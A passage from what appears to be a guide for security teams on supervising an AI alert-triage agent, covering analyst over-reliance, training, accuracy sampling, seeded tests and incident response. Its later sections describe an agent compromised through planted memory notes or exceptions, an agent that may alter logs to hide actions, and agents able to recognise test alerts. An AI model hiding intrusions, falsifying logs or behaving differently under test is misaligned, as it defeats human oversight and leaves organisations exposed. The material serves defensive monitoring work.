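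|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 84 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 68 | 15 | 83 | 25% | 15% |

Someone who accepted every label unread would score 80, so a single score is not very informative. The team should instead record the last two columns, which measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

A and B may be equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates that ability from the amount of evidence a person wants before objecting. It measures the ability like this:

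d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of right labels rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With the usual adjustment for a zero count, d′ is about 1.7 for both analysts, but A needs much stronger evidence than B before overruling the agent. Telling A to be more suspicious would probably make A behave like B, with about the same score.

Whether A or B is the better reviewer depends on the queue. If they reviewed the 180 closed sign-ins from new devices and one was a real threat, A would have an 80% chance of missing it and B a 25% chance. B would also start about 27 needless investigations. At 75 minutes each and $120 an hour, those would cost about $4,000, while B's better chance of catching a threat that would cost $200,000 is worth $110,000. But if they reviewed all 9,753 closures, with two threats among them, B would start about 1,460 needless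 investigations, and their cost would cancel the saving.

The team should also split both rates by verdict, because accepting a wrong benign label and rejecting a correct malicious one both let an attack continue. This takes more cases than one test provides. Even before the split, A's 16 mistakes out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines the rates more strictly, counting only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. This leaves out mistakes the person would have made alone. If A would have called most of those 16 alerts benign without any label, A needs more security training, and lessons about AI won't help much.

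Errors in the answer key can distort the results too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured over-reliance on an AI that read medical images. The rate was 15.6% when all 50 images were scored against the original labels, and 7.8% when only the 27 unambiguous images were scored, against an independent expert standard. Dropping the unclear images may account for some of that difference, but a team should still settle its answer key by blind reinvestigation, as in the shadow trial.

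### Practice compared with warnings

The most useful experiment on training is a 2008 study from outside security, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a program that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the program could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half of the students also experienced failures during training, when the program missed two of ten faults, and got feedback on which faults they had noticed.

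In the test that followed, the program first missed a fault after handling nine correctly. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to react in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The effect is very large, though the difference is only about six people. When the program missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well. One failure had taught the warned students what the others had learned in practice, but in a SOC that first failure could be a real break-in.

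The practice did not carry over to a different kind of error. At the end of the test the program gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the system no more closely while the program was silent. Analysts therefore probably need practice both with wrong labels in their approval queue and with attacks that the agent closed without showing anyone.

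Manzey and a co-author later concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since practice sharply reduced some errors but had no effect on others.

Warnings alone have had mixed results. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments in which 131 people sorted geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real. A simulated AI advised them, and its advice got worse partway through. People told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than people given neutral instructions.

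In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to classify pretend tissue samples by which of two cell colours was more common, with suggestions from an AI. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when told the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, when they worked alone. But in a further experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

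Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Anybody can see which colour is more common, so people who had been warned could look and be sure the AI was wrong. Unfamiliar sorting rules and computer-generated faces are much harder to judge, and a sceptical person may reject good advice. If so, a warning mainly helps analysts who already know how to check the label.

Two school experiments had similar results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 students a text about ChatGPT. Some students, chosen at random, got a version that covered the program's limits and proper use. All of them then solved maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 76 younger pupils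 a two-hour workshop to practise judging and correcting a chatbot's answers. Two days later, those pupils and 40 others saw suggested questions for a chatbot, half of which left out important information, and decided whether to use them.

| Training | Bad suggestions accepted, untrained | Bad suggestions accepted, trained | Good suggestions rejected, untrained | Good suggestions rejected, trained |
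|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, read in about four minutes | 56% | 49% | 19% | 37% |
| Two-hour workshop with practice | 67% | 52% | 21% | 26% |

The text made students reject more good answers, and its effect on bad ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Students who read it made the right choice about ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The workshop had a clear effect on how pupils handled bad suggestions but no reliable effect on how they handled good ones. Trained pupils who accepted a bad suggestion were twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question.

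The workshop was both longer and more practical, so the comparison can't show which feature mattered. Clerc and colleagues also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and did not check whether the effect lasted.

### Evidence from medicine, and how far it transfers

Medical trials have tested professionals, but they don't isolate the effect of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped a good deal without being enough.

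Screen design can supplement training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, three with wrong AI advice. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. A SOC could show analysts similar cues, though the other models may make the same mistakes as the agent.

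Skill in the job partly protects people from following an AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions that an AI had mislabelled, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. So teaching analysts to investigate well is probably worth at least as much as teaching them how language models work.

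None of these experiments trained SOC analysts. They didn't use pilots either, although research on automation bias began in aviation. The life-support simulation is perhaps the closest match to a SOC, because the students could check the program against separate instrument readings, as an analyst can check a summary against the logs. Radiology differs because the evidence is already in the image, whereas an analyst has to find it, and an attacker may have disguised it as something harmless, such as a calendar entry. Participants also received wrong advice in about a fifth to a half of the test cases, far more often than a good agent would give it. People who never see an error at work will probably lose some of what they learned, so a single course won't be enough.

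### A training programme

Nobody seems to have tested a complete programme for SOC analysts, but the experiments suggest what it should contain.

Training can start with a catalogue of the agent's past errors. The team can draw it from the shadow trial, from labels that analysts reversed and from closed alerts that later proved to be part of an incident. Each entry should give the alert, the label, the evidence the agent relied on and the record that would have shown the mistake. For the payroll alert, the agent relied on the clerk's calendar, and the sign-in log would have shown the mistake. The invented agent raises about a hundred false alarms for every threat it misses, so analysts trained on an unedited catalogue would mostly learn to ignore alarms. The team should make sure at least half the entries are misses, replaying old attacks through the agent if necessary.

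Analysts should practise, outside the live queue, on cases where some of the agent's labels are deliberately wrong. Twenty cases a month would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each. An instructor should go through the answers with them straight afterwards. The instructor should also tell them the agent's real error rates, because someone who has just seen four wrong labels in twenty may return to work and reject many correct ones.

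In another exercise, the trainee gets the agent's summary, picks the claim that would overturn the label if it were false, and opens the raw log record to check it. Trainers should score which records the trainee opened as well as the verdict. In the life-support experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had earlier checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong, so trainees also have to practise interpreting what they find.

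Analysts also need to practise overruling the agent, because doing so holds up the queue and may turn out to be a mistake. In a rehearsal, the trainee can reopen an alert and defend the decision to a colleague playing an impatient shift leader. Managers should judge the analyst's reasoning and not penalise a well-founded objection that proves wrong. Sánchez cites an opinion article on medical ethics which advises that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation with reasons other than that it came from the AI. By that standard, neither "the agent said benign" nor "I don't trust the agent" is enough to justify an analyst's decision.

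After a few months, the team should repeat the 100-case test with new cases rather than ask analysts how they think they are doing. In a September 2026 survey by Swimlane, a security automation company, 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict their performance. Puppart and Aru's students said the text had taught them how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they still accepted about half of its wrong answers.

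### Whether analysts lose their skills

Swimlane surveyed 500 security staff and managers in the US and UK, all at organisations that already used AI. Of these, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* reports that 62% said it was helping them develop skills. Job satisfaction had improved for 91% of those who said AI limited their skills and 92% of those who said it helped, so managers can't treat satisfaction as a sign that staff are learning. The survey asked for opinions and did not test anyone's skills.

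The worry is greatest for junior analysts. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (2026) points out that new analysts have traditionally learned what normal activity looks like by working the same routine cases dozens of times, work that agents now take over. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 42% of the leaders in Strike48's larger survey are retraining first-line analysts to supervise agents. In *Where AI in the SOC is actually delivering*, Munshaw quotes Kyle Falkenhagen of the security company Sophos, who fears "a generation of security professionals who can supervise AI but can't function without it".

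Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Pete Shoard, a Gartner analyst, gives the figure in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), but he doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at it or how large a decline would count as erosion.

Measured evidence of lost skill is scarce in any profession. Sánchez searched four medical databases and found only one direct study. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within three months. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. If the invented team's analysts declined by the same proportion, they would catch about 35 of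 50 threats unaided, down from 44.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study of the public, found a similar pattern. People judged news items more accurately while an AI helped them, but their unaided accuracy declined over that time. Some of the decline may be due to tiredness, because it was steepest right after a session with the AI.

Vicente and Matute's results suggest another harm, in which people keep their skill but pick up the AI's mistakes. An analyst who has watched the agent clear hundreds of sign-ins through one VPN service may go on clearing them when the agent is off, and so no longer be an independent check on it.

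### What it costs to keep skills alive

Pete Shoard and his Gartner colleague Jeremy D'Hoinne recommend regular manual verification in both initial and continuing training, according to Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*. The table compares three ways to do this, assuming ten minutes per alert. Full investigations would take longer.

| Remedy (invented figures) | Alerts judged unaided each month | Hours a month | Real threats among them |
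|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift without the agent, for the whole team | 111 | 19 | About one every two months |
| Juniors judge the random 2% sample of closures without seeing the labels | 195 | 33 | About one every two years |
| Each analyst works twenty past cases, half of them attacks | 20 | 3.3 per analyst | 10 |

A shift without the agent gives the most realistic practice, because analysts have to manage a whole queue. It is also the only one of the three that could let an attack through, so the agent can keep labelling alerts out of sight, with software revealing any "malicious" label after about fifteen minutes. The purpose of these shifts is to maintain individual skill, whereas an emergency drill tests whether the organisation can cope with losing the agent.

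The sample for juniors takes little extra time, since the team already needs those 33 hours to measure the agent's error rate. Juniors learn from it what harmless activity looks like, which is most of what they learned from the old routine work. A senior analyst has to settle every disagreement with the agent, or the juniors' mistakes will distort the measurement. Juniors would hardly ever see an attack in the sample, so they need the past cases as well. Those are by far the quickest way to see real threats, but analysts may recognise famous incidents, and they know that attacks are common in the set.

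Sánchez proposes auditing how well doctors perform without AI, but says the idea still needs testing. A SOC could do the same by giving each analyst 40 unlabelled cases twice a year, 20 of them attacks. Each round would take an analyst about seven hours. If one analyst went from catching 18 attacks to catching 10, the decline would be clear, but a drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance. Pooling the results of ten analysts would give 200 attacks per round, enough to detect a decline as large as the one among the Polish doctors.

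## Monitoring accuracy once the agent is in use

A shadow trial covers one version of the agent over a few months, so a team has to keep measuring accuracy after it starts to rely on the labels.

### Why the agreement rate misleads

The agreement rate is the share of the agent's labels that analysts leave unchanged. It costs nothing to collect, since the ticketing system already holds both verdicts. But every label that an analyst copies unread counts as agreement:

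agreement rate = share copied + (1 − share copied) × agreement when analysts judge alone

Suppose analysts judging alone would agree with 90% of the agent's labels, but they copy half of the labels without checking them. The agreement rate is then 95%. A year later the agent is worse, and analysts judging alone would agree with only 80% of its labels, but they now copy 90% of them without checking, so the agreement rate has risen to 98%.

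In Bono's phishing trial, analysts agreed with about 84% of the agent's benign labels when they could see the labels and 63% when they judged the emails without them. The labels were 95% correct, so neither agreement rate measured the labels' accuracy.

Even if every analyst checked carefully, the agreement rate would mislead, as overall accuracy does, because real threats are so rare. If the hypothetical team's agent missed 20 of the month's 50 threats instead of 2, a perfect reviewer would still agree with 99.8% of its closures, down from 99.98%.

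Agreement between two AI models has a similar weakness. A system that asks for human review only when its models disagree will overlook the errors they share. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) calls this problem "correlated agreement blindness". The paper's main safety measure is instead how often a system rates an alert as less serious than it is. A SOC should likewise report missed threats, which requires checking independently which labels were wrong.

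### Finding out which labels were right

The most direct way to check the agent's accuracy is a blind second review, in which someone reinvestigates a closed alert without seeing its label, as in the shadow trial. The team should mix in some alerts that the agent escalated, or reviewers will soon learn that every alert they are given was closed as benign.

A single reviewer's verdict can be wrong, though. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an AI agent that triages readings from patients at home, clinical reviewers agreed with each other on which of four urgency levels to assign only 59.7% of the time, and with the agent 62.1% of the time. Reviewers would agree more often when choosing between two verdicts, benign or malicious, but a SOC should still have two people review each sampled closure separately and a third settle any difference. It should also report the cases that nobody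 can settle. In the medical study, 33 of 500 cases had no majority verdict, and the researchers left them out when they calculated accuracy, although those were probably among the hardest.

Incidents that come to light by other routes give a second way to check the agent's labels. Suppose that over a year staff report ten real attacks that had also raised alerts, and the agent had labelled nine of them malicious. It caught 90% of those attacks, but with only ten cases its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 99.7%. The team has to record the attacks the agent caught as well as those it missed, because it can't calculate a rate from the misses alone. Attacks that staff notice are likely to be the more obvious ones.

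Outside testers, known as a red team, attack an organisation with its permission and know which alerts they caused. The US cyber-security agency CISA ran two such exercises at once and published the results in August 2026. At a government services organisation, the testers took over four workstations, and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that defenders did not respond effectively to the alerts. According to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, staff reviewed alerts about one server, couldn't work out who owned it or what it was for, and marked the alerts as a false positive. The testers also read SOC staff's emails to see whether anyone had noticed them.

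The SOC at the other organisation, a water utility, did much better. According to Bayou Bytes' security newsletter, *Alert Coverage Week*, it caught the malicious file on each of three workstations and cut the testers off, so they had to restart from access that they assumed an attacker already had. They still took control of the network's central account system. People made the wrong call about the server, but an agent without a record of who owns each machine could easily make the same one. Without the testers, the closed alert would have looked like any other false positive. An exercise of this kind can expose a weakness but yields too few alerts to estimate a rate.

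### What a clean sample shows

Blind reviewers will usually find no missed threats, but that doesn't prove the agent missed none. If a share p of the closed alerts are threats, a random sample of n closures will contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no threats in n randomly sampled closures, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

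The invented team reviews 195 random closures a month. Finding no errors in a month shows only that fewer than about 1.5% of closures are wrong. An agent that called every alert benign would produce a sample with no errors 38% of the time. The team would need three months without errors, or 585 reviews, to more or less rule out such an agent.

At the invented team's costs, the agent could close alerts without review only if it missed no more than one threat in 10,000 closures. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 30,000 reviewed closures without a miss, or 13 years at 195 a month. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 47,000. An agent that missed only one threat in 20,000 closures would still have a 78% chance of at least one miss in its first 30,000 reviews.

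Shorter reviews can still expose a badly broken agent. Aaron Bugal of Sophos, a security company that closes more than half of its cases automatically, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. For the invented team, six months with no errors found would show an error rate below about one in 390. That is a reasonable check for gross errors, but it can't confirm a rate as low as one in 10,000.

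### Stratified sampling

A team can learn more from the same number of reviews by dividing the closures into groups, or strata, and sampling at random within each group but more heavily in some than in others. For example, a simple random sample of 195 would include only about nine closures a month about changed cloud settings, so the team might set a minimum of 30 for that type.

Stratified sampling helps most when the team can guess where the misses are. Suppose the agent misses 24 threats a year, 18 of them among sign-ins from new devices, which make up 2,160 of the year's 117,036 closures. The table compares two ways to allocate 2,340 reviews.

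| Sampling plan (invented figures) | New-device sign-ins reviewed | Other closures reviewed | Missed threats found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 43 | 2,297 | 0.5 |
| Half of new-device sign-ins, the rest at random | 1,080 | 1,260 | 9 |

The stratified plan finds about 19 times as many misses, but the team has to weight the results. The team reviewed half of the new-device sign-ins, so each threat found there counts as two. It reviewed one in 91 of the other closures, so a threat found there would count as 91. Without the weights, the team would estimate from nine threats in 2,340 reviews that one closure in 260 was a threat, when the true rate is about one in 4,900.

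Under this plan, a clean result among the other closures shows only that their rate is below 0.24%, compared with 0.13% under simple random sampling. The team will also take longer to notice if attackers move to a type of alert that it samples lightly.

### Seeded tests

Sampling is slow because real threats are rare. Seeded tests avoid this delay by adding simulated attacks to the live queue. If the agent catches 48 of 50, its measured catch rate is 96%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 99.5%. (The range given for the same result in the shadow trial is slightly narrower because it came from an approximate formula.) Fifty tests spread over four alert types give about 12 for each, and an agent that caught all 12 could still be missing 22% of threats of that type.

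Testing a SOC with simulated attacks predates triage agents. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a system that injects simulated attacks into a working SOC and automatically scores analysts' reports by searching them for details unique to each attack. The researchers tried it with 124 master's students working in pairs as first-line analysts. Airports run such tests on a far larger scale. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them.

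In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The inserted images appeared in 2.9% of bags. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the inserted images were also more likely to find the real items, but they found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than on the inserted images. A team can therefore use seeded-test scores to compare months or versions, but should expect the catch rate on real attacks to be lower.

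**Choosing realistic attacks.** Poor realism is one likely reason for the airport gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 inserted images, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for images of bags.

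The equivalent flaw in a SOC is a test attack with no surrounding activity in the logs. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* explains how to stream made-up events into a live system to check that detection rules fire. This tests the rules well, but an agent investigating the resulting alert would find no related activity before or after the event. To test the agent, a team should instead carry out a harmless attack on a real test account or computer, so that it leaves the usual trail in the logs.

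Tests should also cover attacks that look like normal activity. In an earlier exercise at a US federal agency, CISA (2024) found that looking for "known-bad" signs hampered the detection of other techniques. If the invented team tested its agent only with familiar malware, the agent would score well and the team would learn nothing about the unusual sign-ins where it fails. The choice of test attacks also affects analysts. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter that was rarely present. Adding test trials that always contained the letter helped them find it in the real trials. When there were two letters to find, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the test trials. So seeded phishing emails will probably make analysts better at noticing phishing but do little for their handling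 of stolen accounts.

The agent and the analysts both need to treat a test as they would a real alert. Google's sample event is labelled "SIMULATION", and *Synthetics*, the retailer Target's account of its own testing, describes tags that let the alerting system ignore a test or route it elsewhere. These tags stop tests from cluttering the real records, but an agent that can read them can tell a test from an attack. The team should keep the list of tests in a file that neither the agent nor the analysts can open, and delete anything the agent saved to memory during a test.

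*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015) sets similar rules for airports. Screeners must not get any hint that a test image is coming, only authorised people may manage the system, and a named administrator has to run it. Where an airport uses complete pictures of bags, it should reasonably ensure that a screener doesn't see the same one twice within 12 months. A SOC also needs a duty manager who knows about each test and can stop analysts from shutting down a real system because of it. The software should reveal the test once the analyst has recorded a verdict, as the airport systems do.

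Placing a seeded test straight into the queue assumes that the attack raised an alert. Bayou Bytes quotes figures from Picus, a company that sells attack simulations, in which only 14% of 338 million simulated attacks raised one. Most real intrusions involve several steps, each of which could raise an alert, but a 96% score still covers only the attacks that reach the agent. Passing is also weak evidence that the agent would catch a technique nobody thought to simulate, or an intruder for whom an attacker has planted an exception.

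Scores can also rise because people come to recognise the test items. The airport's average score rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. A SOC should do the same with its easiest test attacks, but keep some unchanged so that it can compare one year with the next.

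### Charting the share of alerts closed as benign

Seeded tests check the agent on attacks, but a change in its behaviour may show up first on ordinary alerts. A control chart plots a figure over time with limits that mark how far it would normally vary by chance. The standard limits for a share are:

average share ± 3 × √(average share × (1 − average share) ÷ number of alerts)

In the invented team's trial, the agent closed 1,969 of 2,000 unusual sign-in alerts (98.45%). For a month of 2,000 alerts, the limits for that rate are 97.6% and 99.3%. The team would count the alerts the agent passed on, which average 31 a month, and investigate any month with fewer than 15 or more than 47. It should base the average on several months of records, since one month may have been unusual.

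The chart has to be monthly because, with 500 alerts a week, the upper limit on a weekly chart would be above 100%, and the agent could close every sign-in alert for a week without crossing it. To help detect slow changes, a second rule is to investigate when the number of alerts passed on is below average for eight weeks in a row. That would happen by chance in roughly one eight-week period in 250.

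Each alert type needs its own chart, because types can move in opposite directions and leave the total unchanged. A signal can have causes other than agent error, such as a new office abroad or an edited detection rule. The agent can also be wrong without causing a signal. If it began to miss the two sign-in threats it normally catches each month, the number passed on would fall from 31 to 29, well inside the limits. The team can add charts for the number of searches per alert and the share of searches that return nothing, which might reveal a lost log source earlier.

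### Retesting after every change

A fixed test set is a collection of past alerts with known answers that the team runs through the agent again after every change to its model, instructions, tools or data sources. ALERT-BENCH is a good model for building one. Tsegai and colleagues sampled attack alerts by stage of attack and harmless alerts by detection rule, gave every system the same sample, and stored the answers where the agents couldn't reach them. A SOC also has to save each alert's original logs and lookup results, because a web address that looked clean in March may be on threat lists by June.

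The same agent can get different scores on the same test set. Begimher and colleagues ran Amazon's agent ten times over two weeks, and its scores had standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing one run before an update with one run after it would not reliably reveal a drop of less than about 8 points. Comparing the averages of ten runs before and ten after would reveal a drop of about 3 points. With 500 test alerts and AIDA's cost of 11 cents an alert, ten runs would cost about $550.

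The alerts whose labels changed are more informative than the two totals. Suppose the set includes 200 attacks. After an update, the agent misses ten that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss. If the update made no real difference, the changes should split about evenly, and a split of ten to two or worse would happen about 2% of the time. An engineer can read the ten transcripts and perhaps see what went wrong.

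Monitoring accuracy only works if the team records which version of the agent produced each label. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts could write their own instructions for the agent, keep several versions and choose among three models for each ticket. This flexibility helped the analysts, but a single accuracy figure would have combined results from several different versions of the agent.

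The fixed test set becomes less useful as engineers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes. The team should therefore reserve some recent alerts for testing and not use them for tuning. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing alert filters on data from a later period than the data used to build them, and reporting how their performance declines over time.

### What each result should trigger

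The team should write down how it will respond to the results before they arrive, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterwards. The table gives example responses for the invented team.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The number of alerts passed on crosses a chart limit | Find the cause within a day, and review more closures of that type until then |
| Blind reviewers find one missed threat among the 195 random closures | Reopen similar closures from the past three months and double the sample for that type |
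| Blind reviewers find two within three months | Analysts approve every closure of the types involved |
| The agent misses six or more of 50 seeded attacks in a month | Analysts approve every closure of the types it missed |
| Outside testers or a real incident reveal a wrongly closed alert | Analysts approve every closure of that type until someone has explained the mistake |
| The agent does worse on the fixed test set after an update | Keep or restore the old version |
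| An alert type meets its miss-rate limit and has no open problems | The person responsible may let the agent close that type unreviewed, with an expiry date |

The thresholds balance false alarms against slow detection. An agent that catches 96% of seeded attacks would trigger the rule, by missing six or more of 50, in about 1.4% of months. If its catch rate fell to 85%, it would trigger the rule in 78% of months, but at 90% it would do so in only 38%, so a modest decline could go unnoticed for some time. False alarms from random reviews would also be rare. If the agent still wrongly closed one alert in 4,900, reviewers would find two missed threats within three months less than 1% of the time.

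Airports show how to avoid acting on too little evidence. Airport Suppliers' *Security Training & Consultancy* describes rules under which each screener is evaluated over four months and at least 80 test images, with a longer period for anyone who has seen fewer. Screeners who find less than 75% of the test images need further training. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that at many airports, screeners who fall below the minimum must pass a separate test before they resume screening. An agent that loses its authority should likewise have to pass new tests, on attacks that its engineers haven't seen, before regaining it.

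Seeded tests that reach analysts also measure the analysts, but a team should be slow to judge individuals by them. Buser and colleagues found that a screener's score was reliable enough for a first indication after about 100 tests, and for decisions affecting the screener's job after about 214 on average. If the invented team had ten analysts, each would see about five tests a month and need about 20 months to reach 100.

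Withdrawing the agent's authority to close alerts must not create too much work, or managers will avoid doing it. At ten minutes each, analysts would need about 73 hours a month to approve all 436 closures about cloud settings, and about 819 hours, the work of about five people, to approve all 4,912 email closures. For email, the team should plan a smaller step in advance, such as requiring approval only for closures from the detection rule whose alert the agent wrongly closed, or only for those involving staff who can authorise payments.

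## Recognising a compromised agent and working without it

A failed seeded test shows that the agent is missing attacks, but not why. The agent may have become worse in general, or an attacker may be using it to hide one intrusion. The team needs to know which before it can look for the damage.

### Signs that someone is influencing the labels

Every sign in the table can have an ordinary cause, and usually does. The last column gives a test that separates the two.

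| Sign | Innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses seeded attacks that it used to catch | An update made it worse, or the new tests are harder | Run the same alert through the live agent and through a clean copy |
| Its closures cluster on one machine or account | The machine is noisy, or staff are doing approved work on it | Phone the owner, then replay some of the alerts with the machine's name changed |
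| Its justifications cite no log field | A new report layout dropped the references | Find the records in the agent's search history and check that they support its claim |
| Its queries skip a data source | The source was down, or the agent's access had expired | Look in the source's own access log for failed requests, and see whether the agent skips it for every account or only for some |
| A system that the agent cannot touch contradicts it | Clocks differ, a log arrived late, or the other record is out of date | Compare the original records in one time zone, then ask a person who would know |

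A clean copy runs the same model version with the approved instructions and no memory, and uses the lookup results saved from the original alert. If the live agent consistently labels the attack benign and the clean copy consistently labels it malicious, the fault is in the live agent's memory, instructions or tools. If both miss it, the team should try the previous model version. Each version needs about ten runs, as in retests after an update. The test can't show whether the fault was deliberate, because a bad note has the same effect whether an analyst approved it in good faith or an attacker planted it.

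Changing a machine's name is a quick way to find an exception. If the label goes from benign to malicious when only the name changes, the agent is treating that machine specially. The reason may be legitimate, such as a note that the machine runs approved security scans.

Software can check the agent's citations on every alert. At e2e-assure, which sells SOC services, the AI has to list the log events behind its conclusion. The platform fetches those events from the SIEM, and fixed rules test whether they support what the AI wrote. This check would catch made-up evidence, but it would have passed the invented payroll alert, because the calendar entry was real and the agent described it correctly.

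An agent's own answer about whether it has been compromised is unreliable, because it draws on memory and instructions that may have been tampered with. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents, warns that a compromised agent may also alter logs to hide what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise comparing agents' reports with system logs, which works as long as the agent can't write to those logs.

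The team should pause the agent if nobody has confirmed an innocent explanation within about an hour. In the invented team, pausing it for sign-in alerts alone would leave analysts about 66 more alerts to read a day, which takes 11 hours, while pausing it for every alert type would add 325 alerts and 54 hours. So the team should pause the agent only for the affected type if the fault seems confined to it, and for all types if the fault could be in the memory, instructions, model or keys they share.

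### Pausing the agent and keeping the evidence

The first step is to take away the agent's authority to close alerts, using a setting that the agent can't change. New alerts then stay open and the evidence stays unchanged. The response team should arrange this by phone or in person because an intruder may be reading staff emails, as CISA's testers did.

The second step is to copy the evidence to storage that the agent can't reach. Published advice differs on whether to do this before revoking the agent's credentials. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends making forensic copies before containing the incident. The checklist in *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, starts with revoking credentials. Copying first is usually better for a triage agent, because it takes minutes and ending a session may destroy information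 that exists nowhere else. But if someone else is using the agent's key, the team should revoke it immediately, before the thief closes more alerts. CoSAI also suggests resetting an agent's memory as a quick form of containment, but doing this before copying would destroy the best evidence.

The copy should include the instructions and model version, everything in memory, a log of each memory read and write, the tools the agent used, and the identity it used for each one. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the full context, meaning all the text in the model's input at each step. That text may vanish when the investigation ends, so the team has to save it routinely, before anyone suspects a problem. If the record of one investigation takes a megabyte, the invented team needs 10 gigabytes a month, which costs little to store. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's six-month minimum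 for keeping logs of high-risk systems may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually.

The third step is to revoke the agent's credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that stopping an agent and removing its access are separate jobs. A stopped agent may leave behind a token that still works at another service, and revoking a key doesn't halt a task already under way. The team should try the old keys and sessions afterwards to confirm that they fail.

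### Working out when the agent was last sound

The team next has to decide how far back to re-examine the agent's closures. If the team knows the cause, the review starts from when the cause appeared, such as the date on a false memory note. Starting from the first sign would be too late, because an attacker may have benefited for weeks before anyone noticed.

If the cause is still unknown, the team can replay the suspicious alert through saved versions of the agent. If it has 21 daily copies, it starts with the middle one. If that copy labels the alert correctly, the change came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Repeating the test on the remaining half each time finds the day of the change in at most five rounds.

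Passing a seeded test doesn't prove that the agent was sound on that date, so a team that hasn't found the cause and has no saved versions of the agent may have to go back to its last full trial.

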